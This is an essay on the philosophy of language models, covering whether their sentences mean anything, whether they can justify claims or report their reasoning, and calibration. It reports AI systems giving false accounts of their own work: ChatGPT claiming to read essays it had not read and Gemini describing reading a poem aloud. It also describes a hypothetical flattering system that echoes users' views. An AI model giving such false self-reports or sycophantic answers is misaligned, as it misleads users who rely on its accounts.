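# Whether language models can say what their own sentences mean, justify them and verify their reliability

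## Three questions to put to a language model about its own sentence

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose one writes the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The sentence is false. Giuseppe Peano gave arithmetic its best-known axioms, but Kurt Gödel proved, in 1931, that any consistent system of axioms of that sort leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, used the sentence as a test case for whether a model's words refer to anything. A reader can also ask the model what it meant by "Peano", how it knows that the sentence is true, and how sure it is.

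The model will answer every time. It might write that it meant the Italian mathematician, that the result is in any history of logic, and that it is about 95 per cent sure. It might instead apologise and name Gödel. When a person gives such answers, they are some evidence, because she often remembers what she had in mind. A model instead produces its answer by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier sentence. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that one could hand the whole conversation to another model, which would carry on as if it had been there from the start. That other model would explain what "it" had meant by "Peano" just as readily, though it never wrote the word. The apology is produced in the same way, so it may be right about Gödel without explaining how Peano got into the sentence.

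### How a model produces a sentence

A language model's developers fix a vocabulary of tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments of words, and the program converts every text into a series of them. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a common way to build the vocabulary, which is to start from single characters and then merge the sequences that appear most often in a large sample of text. With English text, the vocabulary is likely to include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". A rare name such as "Peano" may well be split into two or three tokens.

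The model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. It replaces each token's number with a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector layer after layer. The revised vectors are the model's hidden states. Much of the revision comes from attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can let the model connect "it" with "class".

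Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that the word "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector with which the token enters the network. By the later layers, however, "bat" has different hidden states in a passage about caves and a passage about cricket, because the text before it differs. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to a difference in meaning.

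At the end of this process, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite 0.7 or 0.8 as the usual compromise between stilted text and text that makes little sense.

Suppose a user asks who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and the model gives most of the probability to a token that begins "Gödel" and 5% to one that begins "Peano". Because the model samples at random from these probabilities, about one run in twenty will open with the wrong name. Each later token has to follow from the earlier ones, so the rest of the sentence will fit the mistake. When the user then asks what the model meant, there may be little to report except that the token was chosen by chance.

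The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours replies that look helpful, honest and harmless. A person who ranks two answers to "what did you mean?" can judge which is clearer or more polite, but has no obvious way to tell which more accurately describes the network's computation.

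In a further stage of training, the most advanced models learn to write a reasoning trace, a passage of step-by-step working, before the answer. Millière and Buckner explain that this lets the models solve problems that need too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network. The trace is also generated text, so a reader can ask how well it reflects what the model computed, as with any other reply.

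### What the probability of a sentence measures

The same machinery yields a number for a whole sentence. Multiply the probability of each token, given the ones before it, and the product is the sentence's string probability:

P(sentence) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

The probability a model assigns to its sentence does not directly show how sure the model is that the sentence is true, so it can't replace asking the model. One reason is that longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.5 each give a probability of about 0.001, even if the sentence is true.

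A more interesting difficulty emerges from the analysis by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They treat a string of words as the outcome of two hidden factors: the message m that someone wants to convey, and whether the person conveys it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of the string s is then a sum over all the possibilities:

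P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A string can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people want to convey its message. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. On average the models do favour correct sentences, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also reports for the models it examines. But Hu and colleagues predicted that string probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences compared had nearly the same message, and they confirmed this on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences.

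The formula has no term for truth. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses a message, and people express many falsehoods. The token probabilities behind it are also hard to interpret, because they attach to wordings. If the model gives "Peano" a probability of 0.05 as the first token of an answer, the other 0.95 is spread over all other first tokens. These include "Gödel", but also "Giuseppe", "It" and "The", and some of them lead to the same false claim. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to infer a degree of belief in what a sentence states from the probability of tokens.

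### What each question asks for

In the sentence about Peano, the model uses the name, while the question "what did you mean by 'Peano'?" mentions it and so puts it in quotation marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation gives the example "'Aristotle' refers to Aristotle", in which the first occurrence refers to a word and the second to a man. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls language about language metalanguage, and counts a request for a definition or an explanation of meaning as a metalinguistic task.

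Skill at using words is separate from skill at talking about them. Schneider and Anastasopoulos give the example of five-year-olds, who form regular plurals of nouns without any idea of what a noun is. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have the same underlying knowledge of sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer whether a sentence is grammatical. Conversely, a model trained on many encyclopedia entries can recite who Peano was, whether or not any of that information played a part when it wrote his name.

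Whether a sentence is meaningful is also a separate question from whether it is true. Mandelkern and Linzen compare a student, Luke, who texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the same words. Luke has said something false, whereas the ants have said nothing that could be false. Calling the model's sentence false therefore assumes that the model, like Luke, has said something, which is contested. Conversely, a mistake about who proved a theorem does not show that the sentence lacks meaning.

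"How do you know?" is a request for grounds, the considerations that support a claim. A claim's causes are whatever produced it. The two are linked when a person holds a belief for a reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) uses "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and any reason for which the person holds it. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, distinguishes having reasons for believing from believing for reasons. If a manager has solid evidence of an employee's theft but thinks the employee dishonest only out of dislike, the evidence supports her belief but is not the reason she holds it.

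What caused a model to write a sentence can easily differ from the grounds it gives for it. Suppose a model writes that Peano proved Gödel's theorem. Textbooks often state the theorem for "Peano arithmetic", the axiom system named after Peano, so his name often appears near the theorem in the training text. That would be a plausible cause of the error, but a model defending the sentence is much more likely to cite a history of logic. The same can happen when the sentence is true. A model that correctly names Gödel can cite his 1931 paper, which is an excellent ground, but the citation doesn't show whether anything connected with that paper led the model to write his name.

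The question "how sure are you?" is about whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which researchers call calibration. A weather forecaster who is right nine times in ten but has never compared her forecasts with the weather is reliable without knowing it, and her listeners have to find out her record for themselves. Her colleague is right only half the time, but he has kept a careful record and tells his listeners how often he is right, which helps them decide how far to rely on him. A model may be like either forecaster, and may be like one about arithmetic and like the other about medieval history. Its calibration therefore has to be measured, and a high score on a test of facts does not establish it.

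### What statistical fluency explains

Training text contains many passages in which people explain what they meant, defend what they said, and hedge when they were unsure. A model that predicts such text well will also produce explanations, defences and hedges. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and in the last step the model wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read anything aloud, and it was not the kind of model that works through a draft before answering. Human poets do these things and write about them, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that mimicry of such reports is by far the most plausible explanation.

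How far should a good answer move a reader, then? Let H be the hypothesis that the reply reports something real about how the model came to write "Peano", and let E be a fluent, plausible reply. E supports H only to the extent that it is more probable if H is true than if H is false, that is, to the extent that the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

exceeds 1. Training on human text makes E probable in either case. The ratio is then close to 1, and the reply leaves the reader roughly where she was.

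The weakness of this evidence does not show that nothing lies behind the reply. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers train models to predict tokens, models do nothing else and so cannot have more sophisticated capacities. This inference confuses a system's training objective with a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out the later stages of training. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not tables of stored replies either.

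In at least some cases, researchers have looked inside a model and found that its output depends on an internal state that tracks the relevant information. For example, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Lasri and colleagues, whose study Millière and Buckner cite, erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Its choice of verb had therefore depended on a state that tracked singular and plural. We can't conclude anything similar about the sentence "I meant the Italian mathematician" until someone has done a corresponding experiment.

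A model's reply would help if it depended on the state it describes and an outsider could not have produced it equally well. Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same text and comparable resources lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct self-report without such access. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly reports a fever, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. Similarly, a model that rereads its own sentence and infers that "Peano" must be the mathematician is probably right, but any other reader could make the same inference. The hidden states from the earlier sentence could in principle give the model information that other readers lack, since attention draws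 on them while the model writes its reply. Experiments would have to test whether they do.

### Four views of what the answers require

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the model's sentence has no meaning because the model has no intentions that could give it one. On their view, the model has nothing to report when asked "What did you mean?" Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "Peano" in the model's output may well refer to Peano through the history of the name's use among the people who wrote the training text, even if the model has no grasp of that history. Others think justification involves a duty to defend or withdraw the claims one asserts. On this view, a system that nobody can hold to that duty has justified nothing, however good the reasons it gives. Still others think only measured reliability counts, meaning how often the model is right and whether it expresses more confidence where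 it is right more often.

Some of these views are compatible. One can accept that "Peano" refers to Peano and still trust nothing except an error rate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a model's text meaningless but allow that people gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it, so the model's track record can matter on their view too.

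## The view that a model's sentences have no meaning to report

When a chatbot writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, it seems to have made a mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, because they think the chatbot's sentence says nothing at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produces it.
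2. Language models do not have intentions and attitudes of the right kind.

If both premises are true, a model's outputs are meaningless. Premise 1 is about language in general, so cases involving human speakers can support or undermine it. Premise 2 is about how models work, so evidence from inside a network is relevant to it.

### Cases in which intention seems to settle the meaning

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so Sita could be making either of two claims. Which claim she makes seems to depend on which meaning she has in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to rule out the alternative that it depends on how her listeners interpret her. Sita sees something in the window and believes it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment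 and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. If her listeners' interpretation fixed the meaning, it would be true.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. If we add that Sita has poor eyesight and can only recognise people at a distance with her red glasses on, readers can easily take Sita to be wearing hers. With other background, either woman could be wearing the other's glasses. The words are the same on all four readings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no plausible way to select one except by the speaker's intention. If a model without intentions produced the sentence, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

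Their third case is "Malik is quite tall", said by Sita about a five-year-old she babysits. Malik is 130 cm tall, and the average for boys his age is between 102 and 109 cm. Sita's remark is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-old boys and false if she is comparing him with people in general. The sentence doesn't include the comparison, so it has to come from her intention. The authors allow an exception for a model that is relying on the user's prompt. This exception may matter more than they suggest, since most of what a chatbot writes is a reply to someone. If a question about five-year-olds can supply the comparison for "tall", it is not obvious why a question about flying mammals can't supply the sense of "bat".

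Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even the meaning of a sentence with no ambiguity or hidden comparison can depend on who writes it, because the standing meaning of a word rests on conventions that differ between communities. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention has to determine which English she is speaking, since "boot" is footwear in Canadian English but can be part of a car in British English. But she can't use the sentence in Toronto to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect anyone there to understand her.

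### What counts as an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the attitudes they require of speakers can be implicit. An implicit attitude encodes information that shows up in a person's behaviour, even if the person can't put it into words. This is their answer to the objection that they ask too much of ordinary speakers, since a child can say that there is a bat in the window without thinking about conventions, and perhaps without having the concept of one. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat". If her thought about the window contains the animal concept, and this thought leads her to speak, then she has intended to talk about the animal without any further act of intending.

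The answer makes it easier for the child to qualify and makes the claim about models easier to examine. An implicit intention requires separate internal representations for the two meanings, and the speaker's words must depend on which one is active. Researchers can look for both the representations and this dependence in a network. The account also requires the representations to be about mammals or sports equipment and to combine into thoughts that can be true or false, which is much harder to test.

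### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had already argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A system trained only on form, the marks or sounds, is given many examples of e but none of i.

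In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. This works well enough for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A finds the reply meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 this emergency as a prompt, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

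Chatbots now give much better answers to requests like A's. This counts only partly against the prediction that such systems would visibly fail, because Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained purely to predict strings. They accepted that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with something else, such as photographs. Developers now train many models on images and on people's ratings of their replies, so it is unclear how far the argument still applies.

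The octopus's difficulty is that it has never come across a coconut. But people talk about Aristotle without having met him, by using a name they got from others, and Mandelkern and Linzen think that models can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is meant to hold even if models can. Suppose a model has borrowed both words spelled "bat" from the people who wrote its training text. When it writes "bat", something must still determine which word it is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case where the speaker need not determine this. If Sita overhears the sentence about the window without knowing which kind of bat it concerns, she can report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", and her report means whatever the first speaker meant. They consider such uses rare. A model's sentence often has no single earlier speaker whose intention could determine its meaning.

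### Whether a model keeps the two words apart

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. This is meant to support premise 2, because no internal state involving that vector could then select one sense. They likewise argue that because a model has one vector for "Muhammad", the name either has no definite bearer or always stands for the most prominent one. A chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

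The claim fails for the hidden states in later layers, which vary with the preceding text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training could separate the two senses of "racket". At first, the hidden states for different occurrences of the word vary only at random. The network predicts the text better if it moves the hidden state in one direction when "tennis" and "serve" appear nearby and in another when "din" and "banging" do. They cite studies of BERT, an earlier language model, as strong evidence that networks encode fine-grained word senses.

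In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested whether such differences affect what a model writes. They followed ambiguous words through three models with 12, 28 and 64 layers, using pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At every layer, they measured the angle between the two hidden states for the ambiguous word. The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, yet the predictions for the next token differed most at the end. Scott and colleagues then copied the hidden state for a word from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. They report that even the late-layer differences, though they look small by this measure, determine the output.

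Some of their sentences are poorly suited to this test. All three models read from left to right, so a word's hidden state can't reflect anything that comes after it. For the copying experiment, Scott and colleagues give the example of "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These are identical up to and including "bank", so the hidden states for that word are identical too, and swapping them can't change anything. Where the earlier words do differ, the hidden states may differ for reasons other than sense. "Bear", for example, is a noun in one of the sentences above and a verb in the other. Scott and colleagues did compare words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but only for the angles and only in one model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that context-dependent hidden states drive the output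 than that these states differ by sense.

The left-to-right order also means that Hattiangadi and Schoubye are partly right about their example. If a model begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" comes before "bat", so the hidden state for "bat" is the same whether the text turns out to be about caves or cricket. If the user has just asked which mammals can fly, those earlier words can change the hidden state, and the single-vector argument fails.

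A hidden state that separates a word's senses could meet part of the requirement for an intention, since it would be a distinct internal state on which the output depends. But the state might only distinguish kinds of context. In Hungarian, "ég" can mean "sky" or "burns". Someone who knew no Hungarian could sort a thousand sentences containing "ég" into two piles by looking at the neighbouring words, and even learn to continue them plausibly, without finding out what either pile was about. Bender and Koller similarly say that neural representations capture similarities of meaning but don't come with an interpretation.

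Some philosophers would answer that the pattern of use is enough to give certain words meaning, with "and" as the best candidate. A system that moves from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and back again, may seem to mean "and" by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false", and that the pattern is conjunction only if whatever stands in for "A" and "B" already has content. For the same reason, the fact that a network separates word senses can refute their claim about the single vector without settling whether the model intends anything.

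### The arguments from training and from chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens. If it has implicit beliefs, they say, these are about which tokens tend to go together, and if it has an implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token. This argument is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it infers what the trained system contains from what the training rewards. A network might predict sentences about the New York subway better if some of its states tracked which train stops where. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether it has such states.

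A related argument is that the same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so a network can't know that its vectors encode language. This argument seems weak to the extent that it would also apply to brains. A nerve cell receives electrical and chemical signals with no label showing that they began as speech.

The description of training also omits that developers tune chatbots to produce replies that score well on a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply. Stone and Stojnić doubt that this tuning gives a chatbot goals concerning its audience, and so something closer to an intention to communicate. The reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one claim over texts that convey another. They imagine a flattering system and a user who asks it whether P or Q is right, adding that he thinks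 it is P. If P is right, the system answers "Yes, it's P", and if Q is right, it answers "Yes, it's Q". It favours the word "yes" whatever the word conveys. They add that an intention normally commits an agent to an outcome and restricts what it considers afterwards, but it is not clear that choosing the highest-scoring text involves any commitment.

Stone and Stojnić conclude only that chatbots "may well lack" such intentions. A trained model might still settle on something early in a reply and stick to it, and experimenters can look for this.

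The argument from chance compares a model with a person, Sita, giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She could word her answer in many ways, but each would express her belief that the F train goes there. A model samples from tokens that needn't lead to the same claim, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

How much this matters depends on the probabilities. If nearly all of the likely continuations lead to the F train, chance affects only the wording, as it might with Sita. But when a model names Peano only because of an unlucky draw, it is hard to find an earlier state that counts as the intention to name him. So the argument has some force for particular tokens, but not for everything a model writes. It also can't establish the general conclusion by itself, because a developer can remove the randomness by always taking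 the most probable token, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably still call the output meaningless.

### Whether meaning requires intention

Stone and Stojnić largely accept that chatbots lack communicative intentions, but they reject the premise that meaning requires them. They argue that this premise fails even for people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false and loses the point, even though she did not intend to talk about rats. In another of their cases, a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

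These cases show that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend. They are weaker evidence about a system that never intends anything, since the contestant and the doctor were both using English intentionally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that slips have meaning only when the speaker is using language intentionally. They would still need to explain why "rats" means rats when the speaker was thinking of cats.

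Stone and Stojnić propose that rules of the language select a pronoun's referent. They cite "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers reportedly hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is available and would make better sense. If a speaker's intention were enough to fix the referent, the sentence should sound fine. But Stone and Stojnić allow that other sentences have two underlying structures, each with its own referent for the pronoun. Something then has to determine which structure a given sentence has, and in the case of the red glasses this looks much like the original problem.

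The two sides partly agree about "bat". Stone and Stojnić hold that the word a speaker has used depends on which entry in her mental lexicon was active when she produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it depends on which concept led her to speak. Both sides distinguish the two words by an internal state, but they disagree about whether that state must belong to a thinker with something to communicate. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also thinks it need not belong to such a thinker. He argues that words get their content partly from a language that already exists, so a model could lack contentful mental states and still produce meaningful sentences.

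### Why the outputs seem meaningful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are easy to read, even if they mean nothing, because readers supply the meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would read it as a sentence and think of one kind of bat or the other. She would be treating the trail as if a competent speaker of English had written it, while knowing that none had. The two call meaning supplied in this way ersatz meaning.

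A reader can choose an interpretation well or badly. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But if the user takes it to mean the animal, the answer is relevant and she may learn something, whereas if she takes it to mean the bat used in sports, the answer is obviously false. They recommend the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to the reader's knowledge.

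They resist the idea that the text has its own meaning, derived from the training data the way a photocopy's meaning derives from the original. They agree that a photocopy of a book is meaningful because copying preserves what the author meant, but they argue that a model doesn't preserve this. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. This shows that the model responds to statistics rather than directly to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same pages in both communities, yet its pages have meaning. So the example can't show that the model's outputs lack meaning, unless one adds that a model alters its sources too much to preserve their meaning.

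Hattiangadi and Schoubye also leave open what justifies a user in believing what a model writes. When Sita tells someone which train to take, he can rely on her testimony, but if a model asserts nothing, its user has no testimony to rely on.

### What follows for a model's account of itself

Suppose a model has written the sentence about the red glasses, and a user asks who was wearing them. It replies, "I meant that Maya was wearing her own." If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the first sentence had no meaning for this reply to report. The reply would be meaningless too, because it comes from the same system, which has no intentions. It could not be a correct or incorrect account of the first sentence, and asking for clarification would only produce more meaningless text. A model's statement that it never means anything by its words would not support their argument either, since that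 sentence would also be meaningless.

Those who accept that models lack intentions but think their words have meaning anyway would instead call "I meant that Maya was wearing her own" a false claim about the model, because the model had no such intention. Stone and Stojnić discuss a similar, real exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and then asked whether it was actually reading them. It replied that it was reading every word, and mentioned lines that were not in the essay. Stone and Stojnić argue that to criticise the reply as false, one has to accept that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say nearly the same thing, since they describe such outputs as false on their most natural interpretation, so on either view Guinzburg would have been wrong to believe the reply.

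A model's explanation of its own sentence can be useful even if the explanation is meaningless. The user may find that the story makes better sense if she supposes Maya had the glasses. But she would then be adopting that interpretation because it fits the story, and the model's suggestion would have no special authority just because the same model wrote the story.

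## The view that the words have meaning whether or not the model knows it

In Mandelkern and Linzen's story, Luke, the student who texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, first came across Peano's name in an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This gave him his only substantial belief about Peano, and it is false. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. But most people would say that Luke has made a mistake about Peano, which means that he has referred to Peano.

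The example comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam are its best-known defenders. On Kripke's account, somebody gives a person a name, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches someone like Luke, who needn't know anything about this chain. Even if Peano's contemporaries had all called him "Georg Kreisel" and later writers had renamed him, Luke's "Peano" would still refer to him.

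Putnam's examples concern common nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. She is deferring, which means using the word with the meaning it has in the community she got it from, including its tree experts. Putnam also imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", but their words would still have referred to different liquids because each word's history led back to the liquid on its own planet.

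Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument that models can't refer because they have access only to form, and form can't determine reference. The strings in the training text were written by people who used "Peano" to refer to Peano. If Luke's ignorance of the name's history doesn't stop him from referring, a model's ignorance need not stop it either. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and it seems natural to say that he could refer to Peano too.

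Izzy presumably wants to get out, so he has a kind of mind that a model may lack. His case is therefore good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence that models refer. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that models refer. They think the question is whether a model belongs to our speech community in the right way, and they count its ability to converse fairly normally as a first reason to think it does.

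### How little a borrower has to intend

A name's history isn't always enough to fix what it refers to. Kripke imagines hearing people talk about the emperor Napoleon and deciding to use the name for his pet aardvark. He got the name from them, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke therefore requires the person who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. This seems to bring back the requirement that led Hattiangadi and Schoubye to call a model's outputs meaningless.

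Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very slight. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. It also doesn't have to be explicit, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree. Speakers need only implicitly represent themselves as members of a community and implicitly intend to use its words as it does. Luke does both, while ants do neither. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, but warn against holding them to a higher standard than children.

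Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to defer to the community doesn't solve their problem with "bat", since someone who defers to English speakers inherits both words spelled that way. The same goes for "kiwi", a fruit or a bird, in "Kim won't eat the kiwi". Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that one can tell the sense from the surrounding text, from the model's internal vectors, or from whether the model gives the names of other birds a high probability. These are evidence of which sense the word has, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye were asking what gives it that sense.

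Stone and Stojnić identify a word by the entry active in the speaker's mental lexicon, and they use the entry's history to determine which word it stands for. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. An entry stands for the tennis word if it descends from the Arabic one, whatever the speaker intended. The problem of ambiguity is therefore partly empirical, because a network could continue both histories if it has learned to treat the two words as separate items, but not if it treats them as one.

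### Text that inherits its meaning

A model might produce meaningful text even if it has no intentions and belongs to no community. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald build on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work to develop bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. These technologies pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning. The same word in the 423rd copy of the third printing has derivative meaning, because it was copied from hers. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if the page blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare.

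But models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One program copies single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces names in it with names from other texts. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves both the name and the sentence structure it copied.

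So the output has to depend on whatever property holds the words together in the source text. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the property is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string in line with the conventions of English. Their rough test of whether models are sensitive to intelligibility is to ask how the output would change with different training text. Models trained on intelligible text mostly write intelligible text, but they would write gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

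Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this notion of intelligibility is either too demanding or too easy to meet. If understanding a text requires agreeing with its producer about what it means, nobody can understand a text whose producer meant nothing. If understanding doesn't require that agreement, any string is intelligible in some possible language. The second half of this objection seems weak, because Lederman and Mahowald are talking about English and don't claim that intelligibility alone makes a string meaningful. They agree that a sentence formed by the wind is intelligible but means nothing. Unlike the wind, the model has a causal connection to human text.

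### Names that the model invents

New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. The name can't have inherited this reference, because nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

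The picture seems to me the better example. Much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, this may be because the model had somehow settled on Robespierre, and a defender of the library view would deny that it had.

Could the reference come from some other person's intentions? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

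- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply it, but models without this training also seem able to introduce names.
- The developers might have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But a team could build the same model just to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if its words then meant nothing.
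- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader might supply the reference, as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed. On their account, the right interpretation is the one that gives the reader the most knowledge. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, and the frog would still not be speaking English.

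Defenders of the library view could accept that invented names are meaningless while the rest of the text is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this, but they point out that anyone who thinks models have intentions can explain the names more simply. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, by giving predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to work out. Suppose a model makes up the claim that a Professor Lu teaches at Harvard. If we say it believes this, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

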